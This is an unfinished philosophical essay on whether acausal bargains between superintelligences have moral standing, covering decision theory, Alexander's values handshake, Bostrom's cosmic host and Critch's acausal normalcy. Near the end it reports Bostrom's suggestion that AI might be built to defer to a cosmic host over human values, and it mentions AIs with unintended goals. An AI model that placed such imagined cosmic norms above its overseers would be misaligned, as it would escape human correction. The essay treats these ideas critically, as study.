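# Do the outcomes of acausal bargaining between advanced agents have moral standing?

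## Bargaining between agents that can only model one another

Acausal bargaining is hypothetical negotiation between agents that cannot communicate with or affect one another. Each works out what the others probably want and how they decide, then acts on the terms it expects them to reach by similar reasoning. Decision theorists argue over whether such reasoning is sound, and bargaining theory offers some guidance on what the terms might be. A further question, for moral philosophy, is whether terms reached this way by very capable agents would have any claim on anyone merely because those agents had settled on them. The question is hard partly because nobody knows what the agents value.

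### Two copies of one program

Discussions of this subject usually start with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In one version, the players are two copies of one computer program, running in separate rooms on the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe the same situation with a person and her psychological twin. The table uses their payoffs to show what one copy of the program receives, assuming it cares only about its own total.

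| | The other copy cooperates | The other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| This copy cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| This copy defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The only argument for defecting is that it pays $1,000 more than cooperating, whatever the other program does. The argument for cooperating is that identical programs given identical input make the same choice, so they will either both cooperate and get a million dollars each or both defect and get a thousand dollars each.

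Standard causal decision theory recommends defection because it values an act by what the act causes. Let q be the probability that the other copy cooperates. The copies have no causal connection, so q is the same whichever act this copy picks. Cooperating is therefore worth q × $1,000,000, and defecting is worth $1,000 more for every value of q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating with a twin "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign that the twin will cooperate but doesn't cause the twin to do so. Two programs that reason this way get $1,000 each.

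Evidential decision theory values an act by the outcome an agent should expect on learning that it has performed that act. Let p be the probability that the other copy makes the same choice. Cooperating is worth p × $1,000,000, while defecting is worth p × $1,000 plus (1 − p) × $1,001,000. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected value when p exceeds 0.5005. For exact copies p is 1, but with payoffs this lopsided, the theory would still favor cooperating with a partner who matched the agent's choice only slightly more than half the time.

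Functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, also recommends cooperation, but for a different reason. The agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would be best, given that the same output appears wherever the function runs. They compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which both return 7336 for 6288 + 1048 even though neither causes the other's answer. An agent that imagines its function returning "defect" has to imagine the twin defecting too.

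The evidential and functional theories disagree elsewhere. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A simple evidential reasoner abstains, since smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. A functional reasoner smokes, because a lesion does not run or predict anyone's decision procedure. In bargaining, a functional reasoner therefore acts on a correlation with the other party only if that party shares or models its reasoning.

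Many philosophers accept neither theory. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the twin dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in a closed box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box and leave a visible $1,000 behind. A survey by Bourget and Chalmers, which Oesterheld reports in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), found that about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20% favoured taking only the closed one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both. The main disagreement is over what counts as success. According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, functional theorists judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. Causal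 theorists reply that a predictor can reward irrational people, and that getting rich this way does not make them rational.

Causal decision theorists can recover part of the benefit. An agent who expects someone to copy it tonight can bind itself today to cooperate tomorrow, since today's commitment causes the copies' behaviour. As Oesterheld points out, though, this does not help with agents that already exist out of reach. Bargaining with those agents requires evidential or functional decision theory. The moral question depends less on which theory is correct than it might seem, because distant agents could reach such agreements by using either of these two, even if they were mistaken to do so. But whether we would have reason to join in does depend on which theory is correct.

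### From twins to strangers

An agent that does not share its partner's code has to infer what the twins could take for granted. *Acausal trade* is cooperation in which each agent acts for the other's benefit because it predicts that the other does likewise. The agent must first conclude that a suitable partner exists, or is likely enough to exist to be worth some effort. It must then infer what the partner wants, since the partner has no reason to return a favour it does not value. The hard part is modelling how the partner decides well enough to predict whether it would return the favour. In the simplest case, the two agents know each other's source code.

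Each agent can then adopt the policy of cooperating if and only if the other cooperates. A party that planned to cheat would gain nothing, because an accurate model of it would include the plan. But to predict the second agent, the first must work out what the second predicts about the first, and so on without end. Oesterheld notes that Barasz and colleagues showed in 2014 how programs can sometimes escape this loop and cooperate based on each other's code. This does not always work, and a program with readable code is a much easier partner than an alien civilisation one knows nothing about.

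In *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL), agents rely on their similarity to one another in place of most of the modelling. If a distant agent reasons as I do about cases like this one, my decision to cooperate is evidence that it will cooperate too, so I do not need to simulate it. The similarity can be partial. Oesterheld imagines near-copies that differ in a childhood memory, or in the typeface of the letter that sets out the problem. Each difference weakens the correlation a little, but it stays strong as long as the differences do not affect the reasoning.

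Oesterheld illustrates the idea with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter, who called this kind of cooperation *superrationality*. Twenty people each send in a C or a D without conferring. Each C adds $2 to every other player's payoff, and each D adds $5 to the sender's own. If everyone sends D, each player gets $5; if everyone sends C, each gets $38. Sending C costs a player $5, so an evidential reasoner expects to gain from sending C only if her choice is evidence of more than two and a half extra cooperators among the other nineteen, or about 13 percentage points per person. When Hofstadter ran a version with friends and colleagues, fourteen of the twenty defected, even though that threshold seems low for people who think alike. Oesterheld concludes that few of them took the superrational argument seriously.

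Unlike ordinary bargaining, this reasoning can also fail when a player learns what the others will do. Suppose a reliable postal worker tells the player, before she posts her card, that eighteen of the others will defect. She can now learn almost nothing new about them from her own choice, so she loses her evidential reason to cooperate. Oesterheld proposes committing before the information arrives.

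Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, doubts that there is a principled distinction between ECL and acausal trade. An agent that relies on similarity still has to predict what a similar but not identical mind would do in a similar but not identical situation, while that mind is trying to predict the agent. ECL is still easier, though. Treutlein thinks that humans might manage it, whereas acausal trade is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems.

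ECL also differs from a marketplace in that the agent I help need not be the one that helps me. If I help an agent that can do nothing for me, that is evidence that others who reason as I do will also help agents that can do nothing for them, and I may be one of those agents.

### Where the partners would come from

On Earth these conditions seldom hold. People can usually talk, build reputations and retaliate, and they know so much about one another that their own choices add little evidence about what others will do. With more agents, a weaker link between their choices is enough to justify cooperating. If Hofstadter's game had a million other players instead of nineteen, giving up $5 would pay as long as one's own choice to cooperate raised each other player's chance of cooperating by more than 2.5 in a million.

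Several cosmological theories imply far more agents than any population on Earth. Space may be infinite, which the physicist Max Tegmark described in 2003 as the simplest and most popular model of the time. Eternal inflation, a theory of the early universe, implies many separate universes with different physical constants. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics adds branches that no longer interact, and in informal polls that Oesterheld cites, its support among physicists ranges from 10% to 50%. None of these theories is settled, but any one of them would be enough to imply such numbers. Oesterheld also argues that, even at even odds, an agent should give more weight to the possibility of a large universe when deciding how to act, because its choice matters far more if the universe is large. This argument fails for some values. For example, someone who cares about average welfare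 across everything that exists has more influence in a small universe.

However many agents there are, they can trade only if they care about what happens in places they can never visit and want different things. An agent certain that everyone shares its values has nobody to trade with. Treutlein shows that an agent in a large population should compare what it gains if agents with other values compromise with what it loses if agents who share its values do too, weighting each by how common it believes those agents are.

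The agents must also have something to gain from bargaining, and the most likely source of gains is diminishing returns. In one of Oesterheld's examples, an agent that cares only about reducing suffering lives where little suffering is left. It can do one more unit of good by its own standard, or a hundred units by the standards of others, who value art, science and happy lives as well. Elsewhere, an agent that loves art has filled its world with interesting things but neglected the misery there. Each agent can do a lot for the other's values at little loss to its own.

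### What the parties would be bargaining over

An agent's *value system* is what it ultimately wants, and a utility function represents it by giving higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. Treutlein adapts an example from Stuart Armstrong. Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5, in places that cannot affect each other, and each cares about what happens in both places. Alice's utility is the total number of units the two spend on her values. Bob's utility has diminishing returns in each place, where x units spent on his values give him √(2x).

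The *feasible set* contains every pair of utilities that some division of the resources would produce. The *disagreement point* is what each gets if there is no agreement. Without one, both spend everything on their own values, which gives Alice 10 and Bob √10, or about 3.16. If each instead spends 2 units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's, Alice gets 11 and Bob gets 4. This is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off, each judged by its own values. It works because the last units Bob spent on his own values at home added little to his utility, while the first units Alice spends on them where she is add a lot.

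Many other deals would also do. The table works out four cases from the same utility functions.

| Each spends on Bob's values | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Weight on Bob, if Alice's is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10 | 3.16 | – |
| 1.25 units | 12.5 | 3.16 | 1.58 |
| 2 units | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| 2.5 units | 10 | 4.47 | 2.24 |

Alice takes the whole gain in the second row, and Bob takes it in the last row. All three agreements are efficient, meaning neither party can gain more unless the other loses. The last column gives the *bargaining weight*, or how much a party's utility counts in the joint goal that an efficient agreement maximises. If Alice and Bob each separately maximise Alice's utility plus twice Bob's, each spends exactly 2 units on Bob's values, and they don't need to communicate.

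They do need the same weights. Treutlein proves that, under mild conditions, when parties maximise differently weighted sums, at least one could have done better without the other doing worse. If Alice uses 1.58 and Bob uses 2.24, each favouring their own interest, Alice ends with 11.25 and Bob with about 3.82. A common weight could have given Alice 11.36 and Bob the same amount as before. Separated agents therefore have to choose the same deal from many without discussing it. A *bargaining solution* is a rule for making that choice. The best known, the Nash bargaining solution, would give Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.8 here.

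The weights don't measure how much each party matters, because they depend on how each utility function is scaled. Multiplying Bob's utility function by ten changes nothing about what he prefers, but his weight falls from 2 to 0.2 while the deal stays the same. Theorists also have to stipulate the disagreement point, the outcome if there is no agreement, because agents that never negotiate can't break off negotiations. If threats are involved, that outcome may be worse than Alice and Bob each going their own way.

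### Good, binding, or evidence of what is right

To say that Alice and Bob's agreement has moral standing could mean that its outcome is morally better than what would have happened without it. It could also mean that people who had no part in the agreement ought to comply with it. Or it could mean that the agreement is evidence of what is right, much as the settled opinion of many careful mathematicians is evidence that a theorem is true.

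These claims need different support. A Pareto improvement is good by the parties' own standards, but those standards may be bad, and the agreement may harm others. As for binding force, the parties have an obvious reason to keep to their terms, because doing so serves what they already want, but this is not clearly a moral reason. Oesterheld gives the comparison of an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves as a devout Catholic for the selfish reason that her neighbours punish those who do not. An outsider whose values the agreement ignores may lack even a selfish reason to comply. Whether an agreement is evidence of what is right depends on what the parties were trying to do. If they were only trying to get more of what they wanted, their terms are evidence of their wants and their bargaining power. An agreement among agents who had first thought hard about ethics, and cared about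 the answer, would be better evidence of what is right.

Acausal agreements would have *guaranteed* moral standing only if they had it whatever the parties value. In the example, an agreement that raises Alice's total from 10 to 11 seems good if her units buy hospitals. If they buy torture chambers, the numbers in the table are the same and both Alice and Bob still gain, but the world is worse. Requiring the parties to care about distant places doesn't rule out such values, since a sadist can care about distant places too. Mutual gain therefore cannot guarantee a good outcome without a further premise about what capable agents would come to want or what terms they would accept. The weaker claim that such agreements would *probably* be good could still be true, but it would need evidence about which values are common among agents able to bargain.

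Philosophers and decision theorists have taken four views on whether such an agreement has moral standing. The first is that it is morally binding, roughly as the norms of an established society bind a newcomer. This view draws on Nick Bostrom's idea of a cosmic host, the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale of existence. The second is that the terms would be norms we already recognise, so following them would require little of us beyond ordinary decency. The third is that the agreement is only a compromise between preferences, with no authority beyond the reasons each party already had. The fourth is that an agreement can have moral standing only if its terms are fair, which everyone's acceptance of them does not show.

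## The view that the agreement is morally binding

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs about philosophy and technology, gave the boldest argument for this view in his Slate Star Codex post *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). In his account, superintelligences (minds far more capable than any human's) would merge their values with those of counterparts they could never meet, and the will of the merged entity would be the moral law. Nick Bostrom's argument is more cautious. He thinks the norms of a cosmic host may take precedence over ours, much as national law takes precedence over a club's rules. Both arguments have difficulty getting from what powerful agents would agree on to what everyone else ought to do.

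It is hard to tell how seriously Alexander means his argument. He posted it on a day that was both April Fools' Day and part of Passover. He writes that Jewish tradition lets laypeople speculate about God only at Passover, and that atheists may do so only on 1 April, when they can claim to be kidding. At the end he adds that the truth may be more complicated and that he still has to think part of it through. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a point-by-point commentary, treats the date as giving Alexander deniability and takes the whole argument at face value. It also quotes an earlier, serious statement of the central idea, that sufficiently reflective agents in all possible worlds should adopt a single set of preferences as a compromise.

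### One pact across all universes

Alexander starts with two superintelligences that do meet. Humans have built one that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy have built one that wants thumbtacks. A war would use up resources, might leave the winner too weak to resist a third party, and might drive the loser to wreck everything. If both can predict who would win, they have little reason to fight. Suppose they agree that the paperclip maximiser would win with probability 0.6. They could rewrite themselves as a single successor that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. This *values handshake* is better than dividing the territory, because the successor can use each resource for whichever product it suits. The ratio comes from the odds of winning a war, so the argument is not yet a moral one.

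Alexander then extends the merger to agents that cannot meet. He borrows Max Tegmark's idea that every logically coherent mathematical structure exists as a universe, and that simpler ones exist "more" in some sense. A superintelligence with enough computing power could work out what the simpler universes contain and what the superintelligences in them want. One that wants to protect sentient beings might turn an uninhabited star in its own universe into paperclips if a paperclip maximiser elsewhere spared a small civilisation in return. A general merger would be more efficient than working out every such exchange, so the superintelligences would all replace their own values with an average of everyone's. Alexander thinks that joining would always benefit a superintelligence, even in purely selfish terms, and that every sane one would therefore join.

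If the average were weighted by strength, as in the 60–40 case, weak members would get very little. Alexander avoids this with a thought experiment called *counterfactual mugging*. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails it gives you $1,000,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over $5 on heads. The coin lands heads, and the predictor asks for the $5. Paying now only loses you money, but before the toss a policy of paying was worth half of $1,000,000 minus half of $5, or $499,997.50, so you would have wanted to be someone who pays. Strong superintelligences might likewise see their strength as luck, and give the weak extra weight because they would have wanted that policy in case they turned out weak. Alexander notes that this resembles John Rawls's veil of ignorance. The pact would then maximise the total utility of every entity willing to join it.

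In the last step, he says that this goal of maximizing everyone's combined utility "is just the moral law" for utilitarians and probably also for contractarians, who derive morality from what people would agree to. He adds that the merged entity might reward good people after death by simulating them. This would give people a selfish reason to obey, but the moral claim does not depend on it.

This step drops the qualification that the pact counts only entities willing to join, whereas utilitarians count every being whose welfare is at stake. Alexander expects the merged entity to care about ordinary mortals because some of its members will have had altruistic creators, mortals may one day build a new member, and mortals can earn provisional membership by doing the entity's will. But these reasons make mortals' claims depend on what somebody powerful happens to want or on what mortals can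 offer in return, and utilitarians don't make a being's claims depend on either.

It is also unclear whether a utilitarian should want to maximise the members' total utility. Paperclips count towards the total only because some member wants them. According to the Issawiki commentary, most civilisations may fail to give their AI the values they intended. Those unintended values would then dominate the average, and the resulting law might look alien to us. The commentary also questions whose utility goes into the total. If every entity counts, those that reproduce fastest get the largest share. If each universe has one representative superintelligence, some of these could never have been strong in any version of events, perhaps because they want to leave resources unused. The strong would then have no alternative outcome to worry about in which those members had the power and treated them the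 same way.

If the pact matched utilitarianism exactly, a utilitarian would have reason to follow it, but she already had that reason and would keep it if the pact dissolved. Someone who rejects utilitarianism would learn only that some very powerful agents had adopted a theory she thinks is false. Neither would acquire an obligation from the agreement. Showing otherwise requires an account of how other people's norms come to bind anyone, which Bostrom offers.

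### From village norms to cosmic norms

Bostrom (2022), in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, begins with ordinary social life. People learn to predict which acts will make others angry, and their groups settle on norms by open or tacit agreement, with powerful members having more say. On his account, a community's moral norms are the pattern that its praise and blame would follow after slight idealisation. This pattern can differ from the rules members would recite, because people can misdescribe their own practice, and from their actual praise and blame, which contains mistakes. For example, if villagers condemn a man for taking a sheep that was in fact his own, their anger rests on a mistake about who owned it and does not show that the village has a norm against taking one's own sheep.

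The idealisation has to be slight because people use norms in actual disputes. Someone facing an angry crowd can often point out a factual error or an inconsistency. She cannot get her accusers to reflect for a million years, so it doesn't help her that they would then change their minds. Bostrom thinks that moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true, may be correct on some definitions of the term, because there can be facts about slightly idealised praise and blame. These facts can vary between communities.

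Communities also sit inside larger ones, as a family or profession does within a civilisation, and each has its own norms. Bostrom puts whatever norms the cosmic host has established at the top of this structure and calls them *higher morality*. He expects them to reflect far more idealisation than human norms do, since the host's members could do the thinking that humans can only imagine doing. They may have done it long ago and brought their conduct into line with the results. A lone dissenter on Earth could then be right because her view matches higher morality, even if everyone around her would still disagree after slight idealisation.

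Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, thinks a cosmic host probably exists, because there are so many ways for one to exist. The universe may be large enough to contain advanced civilisations, or there may be many universes. We may live in a simulation that somebody runs, or there may be a god. Even if none of these is true, humans may build superintelligences that later become a host. He is less sure that a host would have common norms. Its members might pursue conflicting aims, or they might converge on the same values as they mature, negotiate when they meet, or coordinate by modelling one another's choices from afar.

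Only the last of these is acausal bargaining, so an acausal agreement is one of several possible sources of cosmic norms. It may also fit Bostrom's theory poorly. Unlike contractarian views, his theory says that morality comes from a continuing process in which influences grow and weaken, rather than from a single deal, real or hypothetical, struck once and for all on the basis of fixed interests. Agents that deduce the terms of a bargain from fixed utility functions seem to be making that kind of single deal. The agreement fits better if they revise their values and terms as they go.

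Bostrom separates a prudential reason for respecting cosmic norms from three possible moral ones.

| Ground | Why we should comply | Could the host be wrong about morality? |
|---|---|---|
| Prudential | Compliance may affect what happens to us or to things we care about | Yes |
| Constitutive | The norms, or an idealised version of them, are part of what makes acts right | Not about what the norms settle |
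| Derivative | Some other moral principle, such as deference or cooperation, tells us to | Yes |
| Epistemic | The host probably knows better than we do what is right | Yes, but less often than us |

The prudential reason does not depend on the host's character. In Bostrom's illustration, a worker answers only to a junior manager, who answers to a senior one. The worker does well to learn what the senior manager wants, because that will influence how the junior manager reacts to him. This holds whether the senior manager is kind or vicious. Bostrom also thinks cosmic cooperation is worth some investment even if it has only a small chance of working, and he gives this as one good reason to rescue a bumblebee that strays into the house, though such a reason can be good without being moral.

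He offers the moral grounds as alternatives, and some of them can't be combined. If the host's norms make acts right, as the constitutive ground holds, there is no independent fact about rightness for the host to be well informed about. If there is such a fact, the host can get it wrong, however rarely. Someone who defends cosmic norms on the constitutive ground therefore cannot also appeal to the host's wisdom when the norms look bad.

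### If the host were cruel

Suppose the members of the host enjoy watching lesser minds suffer and have a norm that anyone who can make lesser minds suffer for them to watch should do so. If cosmic norms are part of what makes acts right, causing this suffering would seem to be right. The objection goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

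Idealising the norms might not remove the cruelty. In his 2024 paper, Bostrom allows that idealised cosmic norms, rather than the actual ones, might constitute morality. But the idealisation he describes corrects factual errors and inconsistencies, and a cruel being may have neither. The host's members could know exactly what their victims feel and still want it to continue. A deeper idealisation could also improve the members' characters, but then the terms would be acceptable because of that improvement, and what the unimproved members had agreed on would matter little.

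Bostrom also suggests that morality may have a function, roughly to regulate and harmonise social life, and that a rule that does not come close to serving it is either false or not a moral rule. This would disqualify a norm telling everyone to attack everyone else, but not obviously the cruel norm, since the members of the host might live in harmony among themselves and cooperate in supplying victims. One could say that the function includes harmony with the victims, and Bostrom does mention ways in which norms protecting the weak can arise, but a host could be dominant without such norms having arisen.

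Bostrom considers the claim that if we had developed the norm "Might makes right", it would have been permissible to treat powerless and friendless people however we liked. He replies that this may be false, because moral words may be what Saul Kripke called *rigid designators*, terms that refer to the same thing in every possible situation. "Water", for example, refers to H₂O, and if people had used the word for some other clear liquid, that liquid still would not have been water. In the same way, "wrong" may refer to whatever our actual norms pick out. People in a world with the other norm might speak truly in saying "might makes right", but they would mean something else by it. Likewise, if a cruel host approved of cruelty in its own vocabulary, that would not be evidence that cruelty is right.

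This means we don't have to call cruelty right, but it may also mean that the host has no moral authority over us. That depends on which norms fix the meaning of our word "right". If human norms fix it, cruelty stays wrong whatever the host thinks, but a kind host's norms don't constitute what *we* call right either. They constitute something else, which we might call right*.

If cosmic norms fix the meaning instead, a kind host would have the authority that Bostrom wants to give it, but rigid reference would no longer protect us if the actual host were cruel. Rigidity only means that what is right would have stayed the same if a different host had existed. Nobody knows what the actual host, if any, is like.

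Bostrom's treatment of conflicts on Earth points towards the human reading. He imagines a community B with the norm that everybody ought to favour B exclusively, and a community G with the norm that everybody ought to favour G exclusively. If the two communities interact a lot, he recommends treating the conflict as a real disagreement in which at most one side is right. If they are fairly separate, members of B can say that G's people are talking about what one ought* to do, which is only of anthropological interest to B. A host that we have never met and cannot contact would be a clear example of the second case.

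A defender could say that our moral words are deferential. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms when she says "elm", because she relies on botanists to identify them. Perhaps people who say "wrong" similarly mean to defer to wiser judges. This seems the best way to rescue the constitutive ground, and it fits Bostrom's lone dissenter, whom higher morality can vindicate. But we defer to botanists because we believe they study the trees we were talking about. If they began to classify bicycles as elms, we would conclude that they had changed the subject. Most people would probably think the same of a host that approved of torture for fun. The host's authority over the word "wrong" would then depend on what it approved of and how it came to approve of it, so an agreement among its members would not be enough.

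Bostrom also responds by asking "what hinges on it?" The victims of a cruel host would indeed suffer just as much whether or not English speakers could correctly call their treatment wrong. But if the word matters so little, it also matters little whether we call the host's norms moral, and a person who wonders whether to obey them still needs a reason.

### Passengers, guests and immigrants

Cosmic norms could give us moral reasons even if they aren't what makes acts right. We often ought to follow rules we had no part in making. Bostrom gives three examples. A train passenger whose companions in a sleeping compartment have all asked to keep the window open should respect their wishes, even if strong enough to overrule them. A guest should follow the house rules, even if they seem odd and misguided. A new immigrant should obey the country's laws, even those the immigrant thinks are mildly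 harmful and could break without anyone finding out. Bostrom points out that consequentialists, deontologists and virtue ethicists can all accept reasons of this kind.

Unlike the host, the passengers on the train have told you what they want. This matters less than it might seem, because if they were asleep and you knew that they hated stuffy air, you would still have some reason to leave the window open. A bigger difference is that the passengers have to breathe the air, while a distant host is more like people on another train who want your window open. Perhaps their wish counts for something. Many people would respect a dead friend's wishes about her garden, although she will never see it again. But the reason to do so comes from her wish, and it would be just as strong if she had never made an agreement with anybody. If distant wishes count, so should those of distant beings too weak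 to join any agreement.

The guest analogy depends on the host owning the house. If we live in a simulation, someone does own it and keep it running, though we never chose to enter and cannot leave. The analogy fails for a civilisation in another universe, because dominating the cosmos elsewhere does not make it the owner of our part. Bostrom himself says that there may be regions the host does not control, and his argument is partly about what we owe the host in such a region.

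The immigrant's case applies best to acausal agreements. Philosophers often explain her duty to obey the law by her consent, or by the benefits she gets from other people's obedience. We haven't consented to an acausal agreement, but we might well benefit from one. If it works, distant agents are holding back from things they want and promoting things we value. Accepting these benefits and giving nothing in return looks like free-riding, which many people think is unfair even when nobody can detect it.

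An evidential decision theorist would not expect to receive the agreement's benefits while refusing to comply, since her refusal would be evidence that the agents who reason like her refuse too. The duty to comply would therefore matter most to someone like a causal decision theorist, who thinks that her choice has no effect on whether the benefits arrive. The duty would not apply to an outsider whose values the agreement ignores, because she has received nothing that she could fairly be asked to repay.

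In all three of Bostrom's examples, complying does little harm. If the other passengers asked you to help throw a child off the train, it would not matter that they all agreed. The immigrant example includes this limit by describing the laws as only *mildly* harmful. So before applying the derivative ground to a cosmic agreement, we would have to judge whether its terms were decent, using standards that did not come from the agreement.

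### When a bargain would be evidence of what is right

Even if moral truths do not depend on anyone's norms, the host could be a better judge of them than we are. Bostrom asks why our species, with its idiosyncratic evolution and troubled history, should be more reliable about morality than the average member of the host, when those members far surpass us in almost every other field of knowledge. He concludes that, on this view of morality, we might have reason to defer mostly to the host's opinions, as far as we can guess them.

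But the parties' moral beliefs need not affect the terms of their agreement. Alice and Bob, who traded resources across a distance, might both firmly believe that Alice's projects are wicked. If neither cares, the belief appears nowhere in their utility functions, and they settle on the same terms as before. Someone who saw only the terms could not tell what they believed. Bostrom comes close to granting this in an appendix, where he says that cosmic norms might reflect preferences weighted by resources or power, although they might also distil normative ideals that members of the host share. He adds that we can expect superintelligences to follow prudential reasons, whereas they may follow moral ones only if they have moral motives. An agent could therefore know a great deal about ethics without that knowledge affecting how it bargains.

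Even if the parties did want their terms to reflect what is right, the value of their agreement as evidence would depend on how reliable they were and whether they had reached their views independently. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 judges vote independently on a question and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. And if 100 of the judges copy the remaining one, the majority is only as reliable as that judge. Because a cosmic host would be enormous, its consensus could be nearly infallible, almost always wrong or no better than a single opinion, and we don't know enough about its members to tell which.

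There is some reason to doubt that the agents would reach their views independently. Bostrom lists several ways the members of a host might come to share preferences. One is that sufficiently enlightened minds converge on the same values. Another is that almost all civilisations that lose control of their AI do so in the same way, and produce AIs with the same unintended goal. The first kind of consensus might be a sign of moral insight, but the second would be a sign of a common engineering mistake, and we could not tell from here which had occurred. Evidential cooperation adds to the doubt because it works only among agents that reason alike. The more similarly they reason about ethics, the less evidence their agreement adds to the judgment of any one of them.

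A bargain also gives more influence to parties with more to offer. This would do no harm if those parties were also the wisest about ethics, and the epistemic ground more or less depends on the assumption that great ability in other fields brings moral insight. That may be true, but an excellent military strategist could be a poor judge of whether a war is just. Relying on the terms of a cosmic agreement means assuming that moral insight increases with bargaining power, which is a stronger assumption than that intelligent beings tend to be good at ethics.

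We also can't ask the host what it thinks, and Bostrom concedes that our own thinking about morality may therefore be our only access to its moral opinions. He still finds it useful to imagine how a disinterested observer would see a dispute, or what beings with a different evolutionary history might think. This is good advice, but we can follow it without believing in a host, and any confidence we have in the answer comes from our own reasoning.

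Bostrom also suggests keeping resources in reserve, along with a willingness to use them for moral ends, until we can consult the host or have become something like its equal. This proposal does make use of the host, but he notes a risk. Our uncertainty about our own position now gives us prudential reasons to follow the host's norms, and our successors might know enough about theirs to lose those reasons. Without moral motives to replace them, they might not follow the norms even after learning what they were.

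### The rung that carries the moral claim

*what can we say about the cosmic host*, a post from March 2026, presents Bostrom's argument as a series of assumptions, each of which depends on the earlier ones. The first is that rationality, in some version, is a useful way to think about superintelligences and alien civilisations. The next assumptions are that at least some of these civilisations can coordinate on a large scale, perhaps acausally, and that they have stable preferences about what happens across the cosmos. The argument then assumes that some of those preferences are morally binding on us, or at least prudent for us to follow, and finally that a superintelligence can discover what they are.

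Much of the post is about whether the empirical steps in the argument hold. Many advanced civilisations may not want to influence the rest of the cosmos, and rational convergence may fail across very different kinds of mind. The post also distinguishes norms that arise through contact, through bargaining over influence, and through acausal coordination. This distinction matters morally as well as empirically. If one party can dictate terms to another, it may be prudent for the weaker party to comply, but it is much harder to see why it would be obliged to.

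The moral claim rests on the fourth rung, where the phrase "binding or prudent" covers two different possibilities. Even if every other rung held, we might owe the host nothing. Its members could be perfectly rational and well coordinated, with detailed preferences about what happens in our galaxy, and still be tyrants. A superintelligence might discover exactly what they wanted, but that alone would not oblige us to comply. Deriving our duties from their preferences requires a moral premise, and the constitutive, derivative and epistemic grounds are three attempts to supply it.

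Bostrom applies the argument to building AI. He thinks we have moral and prudential reason to design any superintelligence to be a good cosmic citizen, which respects the host's norms and does not push its own goals too hard. The cosmic order, not humanity, would decide how hard it may push, whether that order gave one vote to each civilisation or to each joule of energy. The host may want us to build such a system because it would give cosmic norms an influence here that they now lack. It may therefore dislike delays that make it more likely that we never build one. For this reason, a leading developer's voluntary six-month pause for safety checks worries Bostrom less than a six-month global moratorium, which could become a permanent ban. He is unsure whether the host would care much about AI sharing human values. It might care more that the system was cooperative and had goals that modest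 resources could satisfy. He also describes the extreme case of a superintelligence so closely aligned with the host that it would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. Such a system would be safe from the host's point of view, but it would also carry out a cruel host's wishes, and do so more capably than we could.

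## The view that the agreement would consist of familiar norms

Bostrom leaves the content of cosmic norms largely open. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, thinks we can work out some of it. In 2023 he argued that acausal reasoning among many civilisations would push them towards values people already hold, such as nonviolence, honesty, cooperation, charity and mercy. He called this *acausal normalcy*. If he is right, someone who already tries to be decent would have to change little about how she acts, and it would matter much less whether the agreement binds her.

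### From simulated trades to shared norms

Critch argues against a common account of acausal trade, in which humanity and an alien civilisation simulate each other and reach a deal like the ones Alexander imagined. He agrees that civilisations with no contact could have something to offer each other, but he thinks simulation is a wasteful way to work out the terms. Simulation leads to an endless loop in which each side predicts the other's predictions, whereas a short argument can refer to itself without running forever.

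Like Alexander, he thinks that trading with one partner at a time is wasteful. A civilisation does better to work out what many others would value and produce that, since all of them would then have reason to reward it. Civilisations can also influence what the rest tolerate, for instance by supporting norms against harming third parties or by refusing certain kinds of trade. Such norms would tend to reinforce themselves, because a widespread practice is an obvious choice for separated reasoners and becomes more widespread when they choose it.

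According to Critch, moral philosophers, and to some extent theologians, have long been doing a rough version of this when they ask how beings who reflect on their conduct should behave. The reasoning sounds circular, because whether an agent should support a norm seems to depend on whether others will, and their support depends on that agent's in turn. Critch answers this objection with a short theorem by James Payor.

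### Payor's lemma

Payor's lemma belongs to provability logic, which studies what formal systems can prove about their own proofs. In the notation used here, □x means that the statement x is provable, and the arrow means "if … then". The lemma is that, for any statement x, if □(□x → x) → x is provable, then x is provable.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), Critch lets x stand for "everyone in the group cooperates" and reads □ as "the group verifies that". The formula □x → x then means that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it will. Critch calls such a group trustworthy. Not every group is, because a verifier can have bugs and people can misunderstand themselves. The lemma's premise is that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it is trustworthy.

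The proof uses two rules. *Necessitation* lets us put a box in front of anything we have proved. *Distributivity* lets us go from □(x → y) to □x → □y, because anyone with proofs of "if x then y" and of x can combine them into a proof of y.

| Step | Formula | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy | If x is true, "if □x then x" is true too |
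| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | If the group verifies that it will cooperate, it verifies that it is trustworthy | Both rules, applied to step 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | If the group verifies that it is trustworthy, it cooperates | The premise |
| 4 | □x → x | The group is trustworthy | Steps 2 and 3 together |
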